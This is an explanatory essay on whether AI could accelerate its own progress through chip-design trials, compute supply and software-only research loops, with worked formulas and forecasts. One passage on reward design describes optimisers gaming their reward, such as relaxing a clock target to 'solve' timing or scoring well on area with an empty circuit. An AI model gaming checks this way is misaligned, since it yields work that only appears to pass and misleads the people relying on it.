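# Whether AI systems can speed up their own improvement by learning from physical trials such as chip design

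## How chips are designed, and what learning from trials means

In recursive self-improvement, each AI system helps make the next one better at the same work. Most discussion of the idea concerns software, since a model that writes code could help write its successor. AI could also contribute through chip design, because it runs on specialised processors whose speed and price limit how much training and experimentation a developer can do. AI systems now help design those processors. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange the blocks of its AI chips. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used its language models while designing Jalapeño, its first chip for running such models. When it announced the chip in June 2026, OpenAI wrote that the models it serves to users were helping to improve the infrastructure for future models.

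Chip design also suits learning by trial and error, because software can score most of the work. Engineers judge a chip by its power, performance and area (PPA), and they can estimate all three long before the chip is made. An AI system can therefore try a change, see the effect and try again without waiting for a person to judge the result. How much it can learn this way depends on what a trial involves and how long the result takes, and both vary greatly between design stages.

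### From specification to working silicon

In the usual design sequence, described in *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026), a specification sets out what the chip must do and how fast, architects divide the work among modules, and the team then writes a first model of the system in an ordinary language such as C++ or MATLAB. For an AI chip, the main choices concern arithmetic units, memory and the links between them. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives one reason these choices are hard. Processing a user's prompt mostly requires arithmetic, while generating the reply mostly involves waiting for data from memory, so a chip that excels at one can lose its lead on the other. A trial at this stage means changing, say, the amount of memory in the software model, running a typical workload through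 it and reading off the estimated speed. This takes seconds with a coarse model and can take hours with a detailed one.

Engineers next write the logic as register-transfer level (RTL) code, often in a language called Verilog. This code defines which values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. The quickest trial is to compile the code, which exposes syntax errors almost at once. Functional verification, which checks that the circuit meets its specification, takes much longer. A simulator steps through the design tick by tick while a test program feeds it inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. Zang, Song and colleagues (2025) put verification at more than 60% of the design cycle in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, a survey of AI agents in electronic design automation (EDA), the software that simulates, checks and lays out chips.

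Simulating a small block takes seconds, but simulation runs far more slowly than a real chip. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild circuits whose insides they cannot see, has 2,808 hidden tests covering 37.3 million clock cycles across 18 circuits. A real chip running at one gigahertz would complete those cycles in about 37 milliseconds. Even so, the benchmark includes only part of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator, because the full design was too large for open-source tools to verify. Wang (2026) also points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that a passed simulation establishes the circuit's behaviour only in the cases that were run. A formal proof can cover every case, but only for the property someone specified and under the proof's assumptions.

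Synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, using standard cells that the chip factory knows how to make. *VeriLadder* (2026), a system for building collections of checked Verilog code, records the results of one such trial: the number of cells, their area, the largest number of cells on any signal path, and the longest delay on any path. The longest delay limits the clock speed, so a chip whose slowest path takes two nanoseconds cannot run at more than 500 million cycles a second.

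After synthesis, the gates still have no positions. *AutoEDA* (2025) describes the steps of physical design, which positions the gates and connects them. Floorplanning arranges the large blocks, placement gives every gate a location, a further step builds the network that distributes the clock signal, and routing draws the metal wires. The length of each wire is known only after routing, and long wires slow signals down. *A Lightweight High-Throughput Collective-Capable NoC for Large-Scale ML Accelerators* (2026), a paper on an AI chip's internal network, describes the checks that follow. Software extracts the electrical resistance and capacitance of the wires from the layout, recalculates the timing, and estimates power from how often each gate switches. A design that met its clock target after synthesis can miss it when the timing is recalculated.

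The wait for a result depends mostly on the circuit's size. In *MCP4EDA* (2025), where a language model drives the design tools, one round of synthesis and layout took about a minute for circuits of some 5,000 square micrometres and about three minutes for circuits ten times as large. Even the larger circuits cover only 0.05 square millimetres, and the biggest chip that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 17,000 times larger. *TimingLLM* (Ashrafi, 2026) describes designers waiting hours for a full synthesis and layout run before they learn that a module is too slow. *VeriLoC* (2025) puts the time for the entire tool flow in the range of months, even for large teams. Small processors can take less time. Tom's Hardware reported that an AI agent from the company Verkor took one from a 219-word specification through the full flow in 12 hours. The agent's developers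 added that computing needs grow non-linearly as designs become more complex.

When the checks pass, the team sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Published estimates of the time needed to reach tape-out vary. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* gives 12 to 24 months for chips on older manufacturing processes and 18 to 36 at the leading edge, though Sequoia was announcing an investment in a company that hopes to shorten the work. Tom's Hardware gives one and a half to two years for a custom chip designed from scratch. For Jalapeño, OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 from the hiring of the first team. Both figures can be right because they have different starting points, so any claim that AI shortened a project depends on the starting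 point chosen.

After tape-out, a team can learn from measurements of the physical chip, but this feedback is very slow. Peddie, in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, dates that chip's tape-out to November 2025, and OpenAI published its first measurements on August 25, 2026. About nine months passed between the finished design and public results, including the time for manufacture, packaging and testing. OpenAI rates the chip at 700 watts and measured a power draw of no more than 550 watts in sustained use on the workloads tested.

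First silicon often has faults. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey by the Wilson Research Group in which 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75% ran behind schedule. These percentages are rough because the results were self-reported and a vendor sponsored the study. A serious fault can mean correcting the design, paying for another round of manufacture and waiting months for the new chips. Even a working chip must be qualified for volume production, and it needs mature software and machines to run in. OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that the company expected only a limited number of systems that year and greater capacity in 2027. Once chips are in service, trials can measure things that bench tests can't, such as how often the chips fail over months of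 use.

Most chip trials are simulated, since nearly every test before tape-out uses software to predict how the silicon will behave. In claims about learning from physical trials, "physical environment" can mean anything from a few thousand lines of C++ to test chips to real equipment in a factory or laboratory. The further a trial is from the real thing, the more its result depends on the quality of the simulation. *InCoder-32B* (2026), which presents a language model for industrial code, packages two simulators and a synthesis tool as a training environment. It describes the environment's signals as grounded in the criteria that decide whether a design succeeds on real silicon. Those criteria may be the right ones, but the environment stops at synthesis, before wire lengths are set.

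### Learning by trial and error

A trial has an action, a result and a reward. When a system places memory blocks on a chip, the action is putting a block in a certain spot, and the result is the layout tool's report on the wiring. The reward is a number computed from that report, and it is higher when the wires are shorter. Researchers use the term "environment" for whatever produces the result, which here is the layout tool. Experience is the record of actions and results, as opposed to data that people wrote. A reward is grounded when it comes from the measured consequences of an action rather than from a person's prior opinion of it.

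Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that change a system so that rewarded actions become likelier. The Kempner Institute's *Rethinking Chip Design with AI That Can "See"* contrasts layout systems of this kind with "analytical placers", which use mathematical equations to optimise a layout. In one of the simplest versions, the system has a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, which in a neural network are the weights. After each trial the method updates them:

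$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward so far, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction in which changing the weights makes the action just taken more probable. The weights move in that direction if the reward exceeded the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it fell short. For example, a system might store one score for each of two placements and convert the scores into probabilities with the standard softmax formula. If it starts at even odds, tries the first placement and earns half a point more than the baseline, a single update with $\alpha = 1$ raises the probability of choosing that placement again from 50% to about 62%.

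A good result from one trial may be luck, so the method needs a great many trials. One computer can complete 1,440 trials a day if each takes a minute, while a team working on one chip at a time, at nine months per chip, would complete 13 in ten years.

The designer of the reward has to decide how to combine power, performance and area, which trade off against one another. *Alpha-RTL* (2026), which trains a language model on synthesis results, uses their product. A system can exploit a poorly designed reward. If the reward favours small area, for example, a circuit with no gates scores well. *VeriLadder* excludes designs that synthesise to nothing, because they leave no logic to check. Wang describes a case in which an optimiser "solves" a timing problem by relaxing the clock target. A sensible reward therefore counts only designs that pass their functional tests, and measures them against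 targets that the system cannot edit.

An AI system can benefit from trials without reinforcement learning by searching, which means producing many candidates for one design and keeping the best. VRank, a method that Xu and colleagues review, has a language model write several versions of a circuit, simulates them all, groups those whose outputs agree and favours the larger groups. It raised functional correctness on a standard benchmark by 10.5%. The search doesn't change the model that wrote the circuits, so the model would need the same search again for the next circuit.

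An agent can carry lessons over to later problems by keeping notes. It might record that a certain kind of adder missed its timing target at a given clock speed, and look the record up when a similar problem arises. Xu and colleagues expect accumulated design knowledge and "retrievable past experience" to help turn language models from assistants into autonomous design agents. The model's weights stay fixed here too, so a lesson lasts only as long as the notes are kept, and helps only if the agent finds the right note.

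Changing the weights alters the system itself. *Alpha-RTL* does this through test-time training, which means updating a model while it works on a problem. The new weights may not help with other chips, since a model tuned on a single circuit can improve on that circuit and little else. So saying that a system "learned" from chip trials can mean that the project ended with a better circuit, a file of notes, or a model that designs the next chip better.

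### The three links of the loop

For chip design to drive recursive self-improvement, trials must improve both the chip and the AI system that designs it, and better chips must speed up AI research. Each of these can happen without the others. If the chips improve but the AI system doesn't, the team has a good engineering tool, but its benefit does not grow by itself from one project to the next. If the AI system becomes a better designer but its chips don't speed up research, computing gets cheaper and the next AI system arrives no sooner.

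OpenAI's public statements cover some links better than others. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its models "are quickly improving the chips that power AI", which concerns the chip. Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, argues for the return path in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, saying that progress in AI compounds fastest when chips, models and products improve together, each strengthening the next. Friar describes a strategy but does not measure how much faster research went. Jalapeño's effect on research would have to be partly indirect, because the chip runs finished models and, as Axios notes, OpenAI did not design it for training. It could free other processors for that work, or make it cheaper to run the models that assist researchers.

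The link between trials and the designer is the hardest for outsiders to see. OpenAI says that each generation of its chip "will build on what we learn", and a second generation is already deep in development. Those lessons could stay with the engineers, be built into their tools or be trained into the models' weights. The AI system itself would be better prepared for the next chip only in the last two cases.

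## The case that experience is the scarce input

Some people who expect AI to speed up its own progress think the pace would be limited by experience. A system that designs chips can read everything engineers have written about them, but to learn more, it has to try designs and see how they perform. Its progress then depends on environments that give accurate, fast feedback.

The best-known general case for experience is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), in which the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI will surpass people mainly by learning from its own interaction with the world. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that learned to play board games better than any person. Sutton, a Turing Award winner who supervised Silver's doctorate, wrote an influential 2019 essay on what he called the "bitter lesson" of AI research.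 The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises the lesson as being that the biggest advances came from machines that improved themselves with a great deal of computing power and little built-in human knowledge.

### Why human data may not be enough

Language models learn most of what they know from text that people wrote, and only some of that text can still improve a strong model. Silver and Sutton think developers have already used most of the useful text or soon will, and that the limit is close in mathematics, coding and science. They wrote in April 2025 that progress from imitating human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", though they gave no measurement of the slowdown. Human text also lacks any knowledge that nobody has discovered yet.

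The supply of experience, by contrast, grows as the agent gets stronger. Silver and Sutton argue that any fixed procedure for generating practice data soon becomes too easy, while an agent that improves keeps reaching new situations. For example, an agent that can only write adders never finds out how a whole arithmetic unit fails. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by working with the proof checker. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

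Silver and Sutton want four changes in how agents work, one of which is that agents should learn from long, continuous streams of experience, because today's assistants mostly work in short episodes and carry little from one to the next. An agent with a long stream could accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain. In chip design, it could connect a layout decision with a measurement of the finished chip taken a year later. Silver and Sutton define learning to include both changes to a model's weights and adaptation within its working context, so an agent that improved only by consulting its notes would count as learning.

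Silver and Sutton also want agents to act and observe through more than conversation, by running programs, reading sensors or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. They want rewards to be grounded, which means based on the results of an agent's actions. If experts instead judge an agent's ideas before anyone tries them, the agent can't discover strategies that the experts underrate, which puts what Silver and Sutton call an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted. Simulators can supply them too, and one of the pair's examples is a reward for stronger materials based on measurements from a materials simulator. By that standard, a timing report from a layout tool is grounded even before the chip is made.

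The last change concerns planning. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent should build a "world model" that predicts the consequences of its actions, use it to plan, and correct it whenever a prediction fails. They imagine an agent trained to reason as people did 1,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in religious terms. One trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Better imitation would not have led either to quantum mechanics, which people reached by testing hypotheses against the world.

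Both authors have developed the idea elsewhere. Silver has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (March 2026), its first funding round was reportedly about a billion dollars, the largest ever for a European startup. The sum suggests that investors are confident, but it isn't evidence for the argument. Silver described a more relevant result in an interview. According to *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, DeepMind used reinforcement learning to discover a new reinforcement learning algorithm, which outperformed those designed by people. This is closer to recursive self-improvement than a better chip is, because the result was a better way for AI systems to learn. However, the trials ran entirely in software, so they support the value of experience but not the need for hardware.

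In a set of lecture slides, Sutton describes AI's seven decades as a reluctant movement toward experience in four steps. Researchers first built agents that have experience, then defined goals as reward. The later steps are to build the agent's picture of its situation from experience and to treat knowledge as prediction ("to know is to predict experience"). On this account, an agent understands a circuit to the extent that it can predict the results from design tools and, eventually, from tests of the physical chip.

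### From experience to self-improving hardware

Silver and Sutton mention hardware design only once, in a list of fields where agents could run their own experiments. Their claims nevertheless supply most of an argument about chips and self-improvement:

1. A system cannot exceed its teachers by imitating them.
2. New knowledge about hardware has to come from trials.
3. Without informative trials, more computing power only repeats what is already known.
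4. Therefore, the accuracy and speed of the available environments set the pace of improvement.

Silver and Sutton make the empirical claim that imitation alone "likely cannot" produce superhuman ability across many important tasks. In simple cases, an imitator can beat all of its teachers. Suppose three engineers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A system that copies the majority answer will be right about 78% of the time. An imitator can also combine facts from specialists who have never met. But copying can't give it a fact that none of its teachers knew and that doesn't follow from what they knew. How much of chip design depends on such facts is an open question.

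There is good evidence that chip designers need trials. Kahng (2017), in *DA Perspectives and Futures*, lists questions that even very strong teams could not answer. One is which operating conditions to assume during synthesis to get the best power, performance and area after layout. Another is how to predict, from the netlist alone, how tightly the gates will pack after layout. Engineers have the software that determines the answers, but they still have to run it to find out. These trials are long calculations, so an agent with enough computing power could do them without touching a chip. Novel devices are a harder case because someone has to make and measure them. Kahng's summary of one workshop talk notes that a model of a new device may work in theory and still not hold for two different manufacturers.

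The claim about computing power is partly a matter of mathematics. Suppose an agent believes that a design will pass a test with probability $p$. The information it can expect to gain from running the test, measured in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the agent has no idea whether the design will pass, the probability of passing, $p$, is 0.5 and the test provides one bit of information. If the agent is already 99% sure of the result, the test provides about 0.08 bits, so it would take about twelve such tests to learn as much. More processors allow more tests but do not make the results less predictable. Still, the claim that experience is the scarce input is too strong as it stands, because a mathematician who derives a theorem from known axioms learns something without making a new observation. Computation without new observations can add a great deal of knowledge when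 the known rules of the environment are complete and correct, but much less when they are not.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a fourth empirical premise, that accurate environments are harder to expand than the other inputs. An input can be necessary without being the one that limits progress. Silver and Sutton give reasons to think that experience is necessary, but they don't compare its supply with the supply of computing power or research ideas.

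Silver and Sutton think the reliance on physical experience "may provide a natural brake" on the pace of self-improvement, because AI systems would have to wait for results from the physical world, as drug developers wait for clinical trials. For chips, the delay would be the months between tape-out and the first measurements. If they are right, improvement should be slow wherever AI systems have to learn from fabricated chips, and fast only where simulation is good enough.

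### Iterations per day

Chip designers have their own version of the idea. Richard Ho, who then ran the design team for Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), the company's AI chip, gave a keynote at IEEE CEDA's *Design Automation Futures Workshop* (2016). Kahng, whose slides summarise the talk, records Ho's principle as "Time to complete a process = fn (iterations / day)". The slides leave the function open, but the simplest version is

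$$T = \frac{N}{r}$$

where $T$ is the time in days, $N$ the number of rounds the work needs and $r$ the number of rounds a team completes in a day. A job that needs 200 rounds takes 100 days at two rounds a day and 20 days at ten.

Ho had a commercial reason to care about $r$, because Google's demand for machine learning was growing quickly while ordinary chips were improving more slowly than before. Ho credited the specialised TPU with a tenfold improvement on machine learning work, equal to about seven years of the usual progress. To keep such gains coming, Ho wanted teams to estimate power, performance and area "early and often" and to run physical design loops frequently. Ho also proposed testing designs on reprogrammable hardware before the real chip existed, renting computers as needed, and buying more flexible licences for design tools. Chip teams would also borrow unit tests from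 software developers, which are small automatic checks that show at once when a change has broken something.

*CEDA's DAFW 2016* (Aycinena, 2016) describes Ho calling for "very fast design cycles" and Patrick Groeneveld of Synopsys, a leading EDA company, replying that vendors would not develop tools for a market that was too small. According to Kahng, Groeneveld also listed tasks that had long been hard to automate, including designs that engineers cannot split into separate parts and architectural choices, where a tool that suits one application may not suit another. If Groeneveld was right, the supply of good environments depends partly on whether building them is profitable.

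Kahng (2018) argues for reducing $N$ instead. *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation* calls for a return to the "long-held dream of single-pass design", in which tools get the result right the first time without wasteful safety margins. This would require models that predict what the tools will do, and Kahng wants them to keep improving as they accumulate design experience. Experience also matters in this plan, but its role is to make many future runs unnecessary by providing a good record of past ones. A team following Kahng might complete fewer iterations a day than a team following Ho and still finish sooner.

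Ho now leads OpenAI's hardware program and uses AI agents to raise $r$. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes Ho describing how he launches "hundreds of them" overnight to work on verification, area, and timing closure, which means getting every signal path to meet the clock target. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a failure, change the tool settings, and try again. Ho also says the work is "a lot less straightforward" than writing ordinary code. Parallel agents help most when their trials are independent. If each layout run takes eight hours and needs the result of the previous one, a team gets three runs a day, however many agents it has.

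### The comparison with mathematics

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that because AI had progressed so quickly in mathematics, AI development could accelerate in a similar way. Whether the same could happen in hardware depends on why progress in mathematics was so fast. One explanation is that a computer can check a formal proof quickly, cheaply and exactly. No later test will overturn the result, if the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. An agent can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, as AlphaProof did.

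Checking can't be the whole explanation, because human mathematicians wrote AlphaProof's 100,000 starting proofs over many years, and so the environment existed long before AI systems could make much use of it. They first needed to be good enough to find some proofs, and they needed an algorithm that could learn from those proofs. Silver and Sutton also point to progress in informal mathematics, which is written in ordinary language that a formal proof checker can't read. They quote DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which found that a model given "the right incentives" developed advanced problem-solving strategies without being shown them. So an exact check of every step isn't essential. A quick and reliable score seems to help a great deal once a model is strong enough to succeed sometimes.

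Parts of hardware design offer such a score. Whether a multiplier gives the right answer is a mathematical question. A simulator can run all 65,536 cases for a multiplier with two 8-bit inputs. Two 64-bit inputs give about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ cases, which would take some $10^{22}$ years to simulate at a billion cases a second, but a formal proof can cover them all. An agent can rewrite such a circuit, discard every version that fails the proof, and use synthesis to compare the area and delay of the rest.

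The gains so far fit this pattern. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* locates them in parts of the design flow "where problems are structured, and evaluators are robust". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports that moving a library of standard cells to a new manufacturing process used to take eight Nvidia engineers ten months, and that a single graphics processor now does it overnight. In the same article, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says that AI is not yet close to designing a whole processor by itself. OpenAI has gone somewhat beyond single blocks with its November 2026 work, which covers circuits used in Jalapeño and complete processor cores based on the open RISC-V standard.

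The comparison with mathematics is weaker for a whole AI chip. No proof can establish that a chip will run next year's models well, because that depends on how those models work. A chip design can also pass every check and still perform worse than expected once manufactured, while a proved theorem needs no physical test. Mathematics is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast AI might improve arithmetic circuits and other small blocks, but a poor guide to how fast it might improve whole AI chips.

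### Objections and replies

Before tape-out, experience is largely another name for compute, because the trials are simulated and a company with twice as many computers can run about twice as many. Ho's wish for more flexible tool licences suggests, though, that processors weren't the only limit on the number of runs. More importantly, extra processors don't correct a faulty simulator, so experience is a separate input to the extent that simulators are wrong or incomplete. If the software leaves out an effect that slows the real chip, a million runs will repeat the error, while one measurement on silicon could expose it.

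Another objection is that models trained mostly on human text have kept improving since Silver and Sutton wrote that this source was running out. A defender can reply that the newer models don't learn only by imitating human text. Silver and Sutton observed in 2025 that skill at coding and using software tools already relied increasingly on execution feedback, in which a model runs its code and learns from the result. The reply is fair, but it also weakens the evidence for Silver and Sutton's view. If developers improved text, computing power and experience together, we can't tell from the progress since 2025 which of them was scarce. Separating their effects would require training copies of one model with and without chip trials, then testing both on chips that neither had seen.

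Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing agents of the 2010s succeeded only in narrow domains, and that training on human data gave language models their breadth. Even AlphaProof began with human proofs, so experience may be the scarce input only for systems that have already learned from human data.

The most serious objection is that AlphaZero, the clearest case of an agent going beyond human knowledge through trials, discovered new strategies in games whose rules a programmer can write down exactly. A computer can reproduce chess or Go perfectly, but a chip simulation only predicts how the real chip will behave. Silver and Sutton concede that agents like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality. They attribute this to real problems being open-ended, with many rewards that seem ill-defined. They propose a reward that combines many measured signals and changes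 with feedback from the user. For example, a chip customer who found the first designs fast but too hot could give less weight to speed and more to low power use.

That helps an agent decide what to aim for, but it doesn't make the simulator more accurate. For accuracy, Silver and Sutton rely on the agent correcting its world model from observation. MuZero, built by Silver's team, gives this plan some support because it mastered Go and chess by planning with a model it had learned. But MuZero could test its model against the real game as often as its computers could play it. A chip agent can run its simulator just as freely, but it can compare the simulator with silicon only after a factory has made the chip.

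## The case for computing power, and the case for research effort alone

Other researchers who study how fast AI could improve itself argue more about computing power than about experience. Some think AI research depends so heavily on large experiments that extra researchers, human or artificial, would soon have to wait for computing time. Others think that enough research effort could keep AI improving quickly on the hardware developers already have. This disagreement matters for chip design because better chips would speed up research most if it is short of computing power.

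### A formula for both views

Both sides use a formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which predicts output from labour and machinery. For AI research it is

$$Y = \left(aK^r + (1-a)L^r\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of progress in AI software. $K$ is research compute, the computing power that developers spend on experiments rather than on training their finished models. $L$ is research effort by people or AI systems. The weight of compute is $a$, between 0 and 1, and $r$ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-r)$. When it is below 1 ($r$ is negative), the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits progress. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

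Suppose that $a = 0.5$, $r = -1$ and $K = 1$, so that the elasticity is 0.5. The formula simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

One unit of research effort gives a pace of 1, nine units give 1.8, and 99 units give 1.98, but no amount of effort reaches 2. Without more computers, a developer with an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could at most double its pace. Doubling the compute would raise the limit to 4.

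Every negative value of $r$ implies a ceiling, but the ceiling rises steeply as $r$ approaches zero. With $a = 0.5$ and $K = 1$ it is $2^{-1/r}$:

| $r$ | Elasticity | Pace with 1,000 times the research effort | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |

An increase in the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.91 would be hard to detect in real data, but it raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024. At $r = 0$ the formula becomes $K^{a}L^{1-a}$, which has no ceiling, although each extra researcher still adds less than the one before.

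### Why research might wait for machines

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the case for computing power in order to answer it. The case starts from the fact that machine learning researchers usually can't tell which ideas will work until they run experiments, and experiments take computing power. Better researchers waste less of it, but once they are using every processor well, adding more researchers does little. Progress then slows, because the easiest ideas come first and later ones take more experiments to find.

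Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are two of the best-known defenders of this view. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research group, when it published an essay that quantified the objection. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy, where inputs are often complements. It cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a similar figure for AI research would make software-driven acceleration die out before efficiency improved even tenfold. Davidson could not trace that exact claim, but reconstructed the argument with the formula. An elasticity of 0.7 means that $r$ is about −0.4, so research could never go more than about six times as fast as now.

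Besiroglu has also pointed out that software and hardware have improved at strikingly similar rates, both before and after deep learning became dominant in AI, and in other kinds of software too. This match would be a coincidence if ideas alone drove software progress, so it makes more sense that faster computers helped by letting researchers test more ideas. The match doesn't prove this, because growth in funding could have raised both rates.

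Erdil's forecasts have moved somewhat toward faster progress. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does to arrive in about 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. In that discussion, published on November 27, Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, spoke with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

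Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly over what Erdil calls the software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI systems have a fixed amount of compute and, apart from synthetic data, a roughly fixed amount of data. They keep finding ways to do more research with both, through many tenfold improvements, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil, a leading sceptic, said the evidence was too weak to justify high confidence in this, but still gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Both thought the need for a plan mattered more than the difference between their estimates.

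### Chip design as a source of computing power

If research is short of computing power, one response is to make more of it. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip project at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to do this by automating chip design. Sequoia Capital, which led the first investment in the company, says the founders' core belief is that "chip design is the compute bottleneck". In its announcement, which appeared in Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding*, the company calls the slow and expensive process of designing semiconductors the primary bottleneck to AI progress.

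The founders explain their reasoning in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. Goldie starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models get better as developers use more computing power to train and run them. Graphics processors, which do much of this work, were originally made for drawing images. Goldie argues that designing models and chips to suit each other would yield more "effective compute", meaning more useful work from the same resources. Mirhoseini adds that chip design is too slow to keep up with changes in AI methods. If it were much faster, engineers could develop a chip and the models that run on it together. Better chips would then bring the next generation of AI sooner, which would in turn design better chips.

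Experience is important but secondary in this plan. Mirhoseini says AlphaChip differed from earlier layout methods because it could learn from experience and improve as it solved more problems. The founders intend to give its successors more practice by generating synthetic data, which Goldie expects to be orders of magnitude larger than anything customers could share. Customers' own designs would stay private. Silver and Sutton want experience because it leads to knowledge that people lack, while Goldie and Mirhoseini value it mainly as a way to get better chips.

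Investors have put a lot of money into the idea. Sequoia's round in Ricursive Intelligence was worth $35 million. SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026) reports that Lightspeed led the next round in January 2026, which included Nvidia's venture arm and valued the company at $4 billion. According to Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, the company had fewer than ten employees at the time, and critics objected that AI had so far improved itself only on narrow tasks.

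If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, the founders' plan for better chips becomes more valuable as AI researchers become plentiful. In the worked example with $r = -1$, a developer with one unit each of compute and research effort raises its pace by a third, from 1 to 1.33, when it doubles its compute. A developer with one unit of compute and 99 units of research effort nearly doubles its pace, from 1.98 to 3.92, when it doubles its compute.

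Design isn't necessarily the main limit on the supply of compute, since developers also need factories to make the chips, electricity to run them and money for both. When Sequoia's interviewer asked about the bottleneck claim, Goldie was more cautious than the announcement, describing the claim as the motivation for using strong AI systems to address bottlenecks in chip design. That is a good reason to expect faster design to help, but it isn't evidence that design is the scarcest input.

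### Acceleration through software alone

Davidson, Daniel Eth and their colleagues at Forethought argue that AI progress might accelerate without any new hardware, which they call a software intelligence explosion. It would begin when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. These systems would find more efficient algorithms, so the same processors could run more AI systems, or more capable ones, which would then find the next improvements.

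The loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as an equation:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi}\,F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it is rising, and $\theta$ is a constant. $F$ is the production function above. If $\phi$ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. $\lambda$ is at most 1, and lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate work. Once AI systems do most of the research, $L$ grows in step with $A$.

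If compute and research effort are substitutes, growth becomes explosive when $\phi + \lambda > 1$. Suppose $\phi = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.75$, and the first doubling of $A$ takes 12 months. In the long run of the model, each doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before, so the next two would take about 10 and 8.5 months. If the inputs are complements, $F$ eventually reaches its ceiling and extra researchers stop helping. With the same $\phi$, each doubling then takes 41% longer than the last. Growth could still explode if $\phi$ were above 1, but then a constant number of human researchers could also have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

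Even without a shortage of compute, the returns to research may be too low. Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho examined this in 2024 and, according to Whitfill and Wu, found it possible that $\phi + \lambda$ exceeds 1, but the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. Davidson is more optimistic, and thinks the returns are comfortably high enough if there is no hard compute bottleneck.

Davidson's first reply to the compute objection is that estimates from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every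 researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

The elasticity also depends on the length of time studied. Short-run studies measure what happens to output if a firm hires more people next year with the same machines. Over longer periods the elasticity tends to be closer to 1, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because firms invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Factories may need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

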